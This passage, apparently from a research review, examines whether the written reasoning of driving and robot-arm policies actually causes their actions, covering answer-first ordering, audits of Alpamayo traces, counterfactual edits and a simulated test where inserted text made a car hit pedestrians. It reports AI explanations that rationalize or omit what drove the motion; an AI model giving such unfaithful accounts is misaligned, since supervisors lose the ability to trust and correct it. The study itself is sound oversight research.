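| Both orders, half each | Think first | 71.71% | 1.87 m |
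| Both orders, half each | Act first | 74.04% | 1.83 m |
| Think first, with improved traces | Think first | 73.85% | 1.74 m |

The rows for training on both orders come from the same trained model, so they avoid the problem with Song and colleagues' training comparisons. Switching that model from thinking first to acting first raised F1 by 2.33 points, almost the same as the difference between the two separately trained models. Lin and colleagues also took models trained only to think first and ran them acting first, and they report that retraining doesn't account for all of the benefit.

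They then changed only the prompt for two general-purpose models that answer questions about videos. Answering first raised accuracy by 1.1 to 4.1 points on three benchmarks. However, answering questions about a video is quite different from controlling a robot.

Results from the model trained on both orders also suggest a risk of reasoning dropout, because learning to act without a trace seems to have weakened the model's use of its trace even when it had one. Lin and colleagues' log-probability score for dependence on the trace, described earlier, was 1.81 after training only on thinking first. After training on both orders, it was 0.31 when the model thought first. F1 hardly changed.

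Thinking before acting sometimes works better. The most accurate paths came from a model that thought first but had learned from improved traces. Lin and colleagues made these traces by extracting the relevant cues from each scene, using rules to derive the decision from them, and having a language model put the result into words. The traces were about 40% shorter and mentioned far fewer irrelevant details. Thinking first also helped a weaker model that had learned to connect images with text but had no general driving training. Its F1 rose from 63.73% without reasoning to 68.89% with it.

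On LIBERO-90, an arm policy based on OpenVLA succeeded in 67.1% of episodes when it generated its reasoning before the action and 69.2% when it generated the action first. If each figure comes from a single run of 900 episodes, chance could explain the difference. Lin and colleagues left out episodes in which the arm never moved, which could affect the comparison if one order caused more of them.

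### What an explanation can tell once the action is fixed

An explanation that comes after the action can't have caused it, but it may still be accurate. A driver who brakes by reflex can correctly say afterwards that a child ran into the road. A network that generates its explanation in the same pass as the action still has its intermediate results for the image and the action, so the explanation could in principle identify what the action depended on.

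Little in the training encourages the policy to report what produced its action. Lin and colleagues used the same reasoning labels whether the reasoning came before or after the action. The policy learns to write what an annotator would say about the scene and the action, and it can do that well without using information about what produced the action.

If a policy generates its reasoning before acting, a supervisor can read the plan and correct it before the robot moves, as Zawalski and colleagues did on a real arm. Editing an explanation that comes after the action can't change that action, though it could influence the next one if the policy keeps the text in its input. The advantage of acting first is that the robot doesn't have to wait for the explanation. In Lin and colleagues' navigation task, a trace averaged 130 tokens and the decision took three, so the model could produce its decision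 after three tokens instead of about 133.

Some of the tests described so far no longer apply, because cutting or falsifying the explanation can't change an action that is already fixed. These tests will always show no effect, so that result isn't evidence that the explanation is false. Tests that change the input, such as erasing a cited object or adding a misleading cue, still work.

Because the action is now part of the input to the explanation, researchers could also replace it with one the policy didn't choose and have the policy continue. Suppose the policy chose to turn right at an exit sign, and researchers change this to a left turn. If the policy invents a reason for turning left, its explanations justify whatever action they follow. If it writes that the sign points right and the turn looks wrong, the explanation contains information about the scene that doesn't come from the action.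 Even then, the policy might be working out the answer again instead of reporting how it made the original choice. It would help to repeat the test with a misleading cue that had changed the original choice. An accurate report would mention the cue, whereas a fresh and careful look at the scene would point to the correct turn.

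## Whether physical consequences make faithfulness easier to verify

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, its trace usually ends by stating the answer, so a match between the two shows very little. A robot's motion is separate from its text, which makes some false statements easy to catch. For example, a video can show whether a car stopped, and this may contradict what the model wrote. Video is much less help in showing that the text produced the motion, which is usually harder to test in a robot than in a language model.

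### Checking the text against the scene

A driving trace mentions vehicles, lights and lanes, which a person can look for in the camera images. Yu and colleagues had annotators check 150 traces from Alpamayo 1.5 this way without looking at the trajectory, which avoids the anchoring that affects labels written with the trajectory in view. The annotators rejected 50 traces, 43 of them at least partly because a statement about the scene was wrong or had no visible support. In one, the model wrote that it would keep its distance from the vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. The annotators accepted 61 of 75 traces about lane keeping, but only 16 of 42 about lane changes.

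In a simulator, a program can check a policy's statements about the scene against the true state of every object. In *VLADriveBench*, when ORION's output mentioned a traffic light that was red and less than 10 m away, it gave the right colour in only 54.0% of cases.

Researchers can also use a simulator to restore a starting state, change one thing and run the policy again. This is useful but no advantage over text, because they can rerun a language model on the same prompt as often as they like. The advantage of a robot is that it provides an independent record of the scene and the motion. The record of the scene can't show on its own whether a trace is faithful, because a trace that misdescribes the scene is still faithful if the model acted on that mistake.

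### The audit of Alpamayo-R1

Mayumu and colleagues audited 300 outputs from Alpamayo-R1, comparing the traces with both the scene and the planned path. They report an overall reasoning fidelity of 42.5%. This figure is the average of a score for objects (35.3%) and a score for actions (49.6%) over the 282 outputs with labelled obstacles, not the share of traces that were faithful.

The object score divides the number of objects in both the trace and the labels by the number in either. Suppose a model writes "slow down for the car ahead", and the labels also list a car in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement. The score is 1/3, although the sentence is correct. A pedestrian counts as relevant anywhere within 30 m ahead of or behind the car and 15 m to either side. Alpamayo's traces typically give one decision and its cause, so the score penalizes them for omitting objects that had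 no bearing on the decision. The trace left out a pedestrian in 94 outputs. Some of these omissions may be serious, but the count doesn't distinguish someone stepping off the kerb from someone walking behind the car.

The action score is also hard to interpret. Mayumu and colleagues count 78 mismatches between stated and planned actions, too few to explain a score of 49.6%. Some outputs probably lost credit because the keyword search found no action it could check.

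The finding that the planned path continued in 37.9% of stated stops is clearer, but the published percentages are consistent only with 11 cases out of 29. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 56%, and the range should be wider still because each clip supplied three runs. The test also counts any stop after 6.4 seconds as a failure, so a car braking from 15 m/s at a comfortable 2 m/s² would fail because it would still be moving at 2.2 m/s.

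Stated nudges matched the path every time, whereas Manalu and colleagues found that the same model's path ended on the stated side only about half the time. Much of this difference probably comes from the rules used to interpret the motion. On a bend with a radius of 200 m, a car that stays in its lane moves 4 m sideways over 40 m of road, which looks like a lane change in raw coordinates. Yu and colleagues therefore described each path relative to the mapped lane. With this information, four language models' F1 scores for spotting mismatches rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82.

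### When the robot fails to carry out its plan

A mismatch can also come from poor execution, which Wu and colleagues include in their "faithfulness gap". To close the gap, they have the policy write a plan and then generate up to ten candidate action sequences from the same state. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence, and GPT-4o judges from the images whether the outcome fulfils the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. On ten long LIBERO tasks, this gave success rates of 94 to 97%. With changed backgrounds and camera angles, success was only 45%, but still more than 17 points above the next-best method. The policy could therefore often do what it had written when it could generate several candidates.

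Repeated tries under one plan don't show whether the plan mattered. Imagine two policies that each make ten attempts under two different plans:

| Written plan | Policy A picks up | Policy B picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the soup | Soup 7 times, cream cheese 3 times | Soup 7 times, cream cheese 3 times |
| Pick up the cream cheese | Soup twice, cream cheese 8 times | Soup 7 times, cream cheese 3 times |

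Both policies fail three times out of ten under the soup plan. Changing the plan shows that policy A uses its text but sometimes makes mistakes, while policy B ignores its text.

A real arm can't repeat attempts in this way, since a failed grasp may have moved the can. Wu and colleagues suggest predicting the outcomes with a learned world model (a network that predicts what the robot would see) or a digital twin (a simulated copy of the actual scene). A mismatch could then also come from an error in the prediction.

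Some mismatches are only a matter of timing. In *VLADriveBench*, Alpamayo 1.5's stated and planned speed changes agreed in only 13% of cases when the car was 10 to 20 m from a stopped car in its lane. *VLADriveBench* attributes such drops in agreement to the model braking early, so that the car is soon crawling while the trace still calls for braking. Someone watching the car would see that it had slowed down as it should.

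### When the text and the motion have a common cause

ORION's stated and planned speed changes agreed in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5 scored lower in most scenarios, yet inserted text had a sensible effect on it and a strange one on ORION. The only hand-written trace that made ORION brake more than usual called for acceleration. A trace that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened ORION's path by 0.846 m, almost twice as much as a genuine braking trace did.

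This is probably because ORION's text and path respond separately to the same images. A researcher who ranked the two models by agreement would conclude that ORION's reasoning was more faithful, even though the meaning of that reasoning had less influence on the motion.

A match between the stated action and the planned one is also weak evidence of faithfulness when the action is the usual one. Every time Alpamayo-R1 wrote that it would keep to its lane, its planned path did so, but cars keep to their lanes most of the time anyway.

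Mayumu and colleagues' formal definition has the same problem. They define a perfectly faithful model as one whose reasoning adds no information about the trajectory once the scene is known. A policy that ignores its trace satisfies this definition, because its actions depend only on the scene, so p(a | z, o) = p(a | o).

### A car with two reasons to brake

Suppose a car approaches a crossing with a red light and a pedestrian in the road. The model writes "stop for the red light", and the car brakes. The light is red, the motion matches the words, and the stated reason is a good one. At least five kinds of policy would produce this result, and they differ in what they would do if one or both causes were absent:

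| What the policy brakes for | Light and pedestrian | Light only | Pedestrian only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The light | Brakes | Brakes | Continues | Continues |
| The pedestrian | Brakes | Continues | Brakes | Continues |
| Either one | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes | Continues |
| Only both together | Brakes | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Any crossing | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |

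The reason a car brakes matters for safety. A car that brakes only for the pedestrian will run the red light when the crossing is empty, and one that brakes only for the light may drive off on green while the pedestrian is still in the road.

A researcher has to test the policy with the red light erased, with the pedestrian erased, and with both erased. If either one is enough to make the policy brake, it will still brake when only one is erased, so the first two tests alone would suggest that neither mattered. The sentence about the red light is true but incomplete for such a policy, and it would be false if the policy braked only for the pedestrian.

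A robot's motion sometimes reveals more about what it was responding to than a yes-or-no answer would. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs to brake at 2 m/s² to stop at a line 25 m ahead, but at 3.3 m/s² to stop short of a pedestrian 15 m ahead. Hard braking would then suggest that the car was responding to the pedestrian. If the pedestrian were just beyond the line, stopping for either would require about the same braking, so the motion would not show which one the car was responding to.

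All these tests change the scene and let the model write a new trace, so they show which object affected the motion but not whether the words did. To test the words, a researcher could use a scene with only the red light, erase the light from the images and keep the original sentence in the trace. If the car still brakes, but doesn't brake when a neutral sentence replaces the original, the sentence has influenced the motion. If the car keeps driving despite the original sentence, the images determined the motion.

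*VLADriveBench* makes the cause of braking clearer by putting one critical feature in each scene, such as a pedestrian or a stopped car, with no other traffic. But this leaves out the crowded scenes in which a supervisor would most need the explanation. Editing real footage to erase the object an explanation cites keeps the scene crowded, but it also keeps any other reasons to brake.

### Experiments too dangerous for a road

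The same benchmark includes an experiment that would be too dangerous to run with a real pedestrian. The researchers placed an obstacle on the road and kept inserting a trace into Alpamayo 1.5 which said that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a car blocking the lane.

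This is strong evidence that the text can influence the motion, since only the text differed from the runs in which the car stopped. It also suggests that the influence depends on how prominent the obstacle is. Researchers could look for the same effect on a test track with dummies, but they couldn't exactly reproduce the light, the car's position and the timing, so they would need many trials to separate the effect of the text from ordinary variation.

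The simulator also has a drawback, because its images are unfamiliar to Alpamayo. On an empty suburban road in the simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it failed to complete the route in any of four trials. When the researchers inserted text calling for acceleration, it completed the route every time. Text may influence the model more when the images are unfamiliar, so *VLADriveBench* treats the effect sizes it reports for the Alpamayo models as upper limits.

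### Mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues formally distinguish agreement from causation. A policy is mechanistically faithful if it computes its action through the trace. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker and requires the scene, the text and the motion to fit together, which someone can judge from recordings without editing anything.

They divide a driving trace into a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision about speed and direction (z₃). For the decision, mechanistic faithfulness requires that

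p(a | do(z₃ = z′₃), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z′₃)

The term "do" means that a researcher sets the decision to z′₃ instead of letting the model write it. The right-hand side contains neither the observation nor the earlier text, so the path may depend only on the new decision.

Taken literally, this standard is too strict for driving. The words "keep the lane" don't specify how the road bends or how fast the car is moving, and a policy needs both to plan a path. A more realistic standard would let the observation affect how the car carries out a decision, but not which decision it makes.

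Behavioural faithfulness consists of five checks:

- Does the description fit the camera image?
- Does the justification follow from the description?
- Does the decision follow from the justification?
- Does the path carry out the decision?
- Does the path also do what the justification calls for?

The last check covers cases in which the path fits the short label for the decision but not its justification. For example, the decision might be "yield", and the justification might describe slowing down well before a crossing. A path in which the vehicle brakes hard at the last moment fits the decision but not the justification.

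If R is 1 when two items are consistent and 0 when they aren't, the result for a whole trace is

F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

If any check fails, F is zero. Only the checks that involve the image or the path use physical evidence. The other two compare pieces of text, which researchers could also do for a language model.

Foutter and colleagues sketch a proof that a mechanistically faithful policy always has F = 1 if the consistency judge makes no mistakes. Such a policy generates each step from the one before it, so the four pairs of neighbouring steps are consistent. The fifth check, whether the path can be traced to the justification, also passes because the justification can affect the path only through the decision. A single inconsistent trace would therefore prove that the policy isn't mechanistically faithful.

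The weak point is the assumption that when a policy generates one step from another, the two also agree in meaning. A policy might turn left whenever it writes "turn right". Its path would then depend entirely on its text but fail the check against the decision. Similarly, the arm policy that mistook a hammer for a screwdriver would fail the check against the image even if the arm did exactly what the text said. So F = 1 is necessary only for a policy that also perceives the scene correctly, uses words in their ordinary sense and carries out its decisions successfully.

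Passing all five checks does not prove that the text is faithful, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A car could compute its braking directly from the image of a red light, yet pass every check by also writing that the light is red, that it must therefore stop, and that it will stop. If a researcher changes the written decision to "keep speed" and the car brakes anyway, the text was a rationalization, which no recording of the unedited run could have revealed.

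Foutter and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and it agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95% of examples, depending on the check. If it wrongly failed consistent steps as often as it disagreed with people, and its errors were independent, a perfectly consistent trace would pass all five checks only about 56% of the time. One failed check therefore doesn't prove that a trace is inconsistent, but it is a reason to look more closely.

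### Better driving without better reasoning

The comparison of 200 samples from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning found that the path often improved when the reasoning didn't. It measured the path's accuracy separately in the sideways direction and the direction of travel.

The further-trained version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its reasoning had improved. But it also improved when neither version's reasoning fitted the scene, and when the annotator preferred the earlier version's reasoning. When the two versions reasoned similarly, accuracy in the direction of travel improved by about the same amount whether or not the reasoning fitted the scene.

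If the reasoning stayed essentially the same, better reasoning can't explain the better path. The network must have changed how it turns images and text into motion. It may have learned to bypass the trace, as Foutter and colleagues suspect, or to follow the same reasoning more precisely. Either change could bring the path closer to the human driver's. Researchers could better distinguish the two by giving each version of the model the other's traces and measuring how much of the improvement transfers with them.

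### Sixty-six painted-in hazards

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether both a model's trace and its path respond to a sudden hazard. They used Gemini to add one hazard, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving against traffic or a fallen cyclist, to each of 66 recorded scenes. Each model produced a trace and a path for the original and altered versions of each scene. Gemini then judged the changes without being told what the hazard was. It scored the trace, the path and the causal consistency between them separately, and only full marks counted as a success.

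The best model responded correctly in both words and path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. It was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded both passing the five checks and producing accurate paths. Two comparison models were trained from the same starting point with different rewards. The counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages, with 65 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 66 for the others.

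| Model | Words responded | Path responded | Both, consistently | Both expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the five checks | 12 | 21 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Rewarded for reasoning like the reference trace | 6 | 14 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Rewarded for path accuracy only | 11 | 16 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1.7 |

Foutter and colleagues describe the best model's result as 1.6 times Alpamayo-1.5's, but the difference is two scenes. The plausible range is about 3 to 17% for the best model and 2 to 13% for Alpamayo-1.5, so the test can't show which is better. Gemini also made the hazards, labelled the data behind the reward for the five checks and judged the results, which could favour the model trained on its labels.

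The last column gives the expected number of scenes in which both the words and the path would respond if they were independent. For the best model, this is 12 × 21 / 66 = 3.8. The actual counts are only slightly higher, so coincidence could account for most of the joint successes. Easily visible hazards could account for the rest, because they would make both responses more likely even if the model's text had no effect on its path.

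In three of the four models, the path also responded more often than the words did. The best model must have had at least nine scenes in which the path reacted properly and the words didn't. Some of these mismatches may be sampling noise, which a second run on each unaltered scene would help to measure. But if the reactions were real, a supervisor who read the trace would not have learned why the car changed course.

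Mayumu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they blurred and partly covered the front camera images. In 38 of 265 cases, the path changed while the wording of the explanation stayed exactly the same. They classed the 221 cases in which both changed as faithful. This classification is generous because changing only the random seed had altered the explanation in 88 of the 100 clips, so many of the changes in wording probably had nothing to do with the images.

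### What physical evidence can refute

Physical evidence can refute much of what a model writes, but testing whether the text affects the robot's actions requires editing the reasoning trace.

| Claim | What could refute it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The objects in the trace are there | A record of the scene | Whether the model acted on its mistake |
| The robot does what it wrote | A record of the motion, with a tolerance and a deadline | Whether it ignored the text or failed to carry it out |
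| The cited object caused the action | Removing the object when no other cause is present | What did cause the action |
| The words influenced the action | Changing the words while the scene stays fixed | Whether other words would have had an effect |
| The trace omits no important influence | Changing an influence that the trace doesn't mention | How many other influences it omits |

Failing to refute a claim is weaker evidence than refuting it, especially when the claim is that the words influenced the action. If one edit to the text in one scene doesn't change the action, that may only mean that the images determined the action in that scene regardless of the text.

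A mismatch between the trace and the car's path can still be a useful warning before anyone knows its cause. Among the 100 traces that Yu and colleagues judged reliable, the path was unsafe in 7 of the 26 cases where it didn't match the trace and in 2 of the 74 where it did. A supervisor who sees a mismatch has reason to intervene, whether the policy didn't use the trace or used it but failed to produce a matching path.
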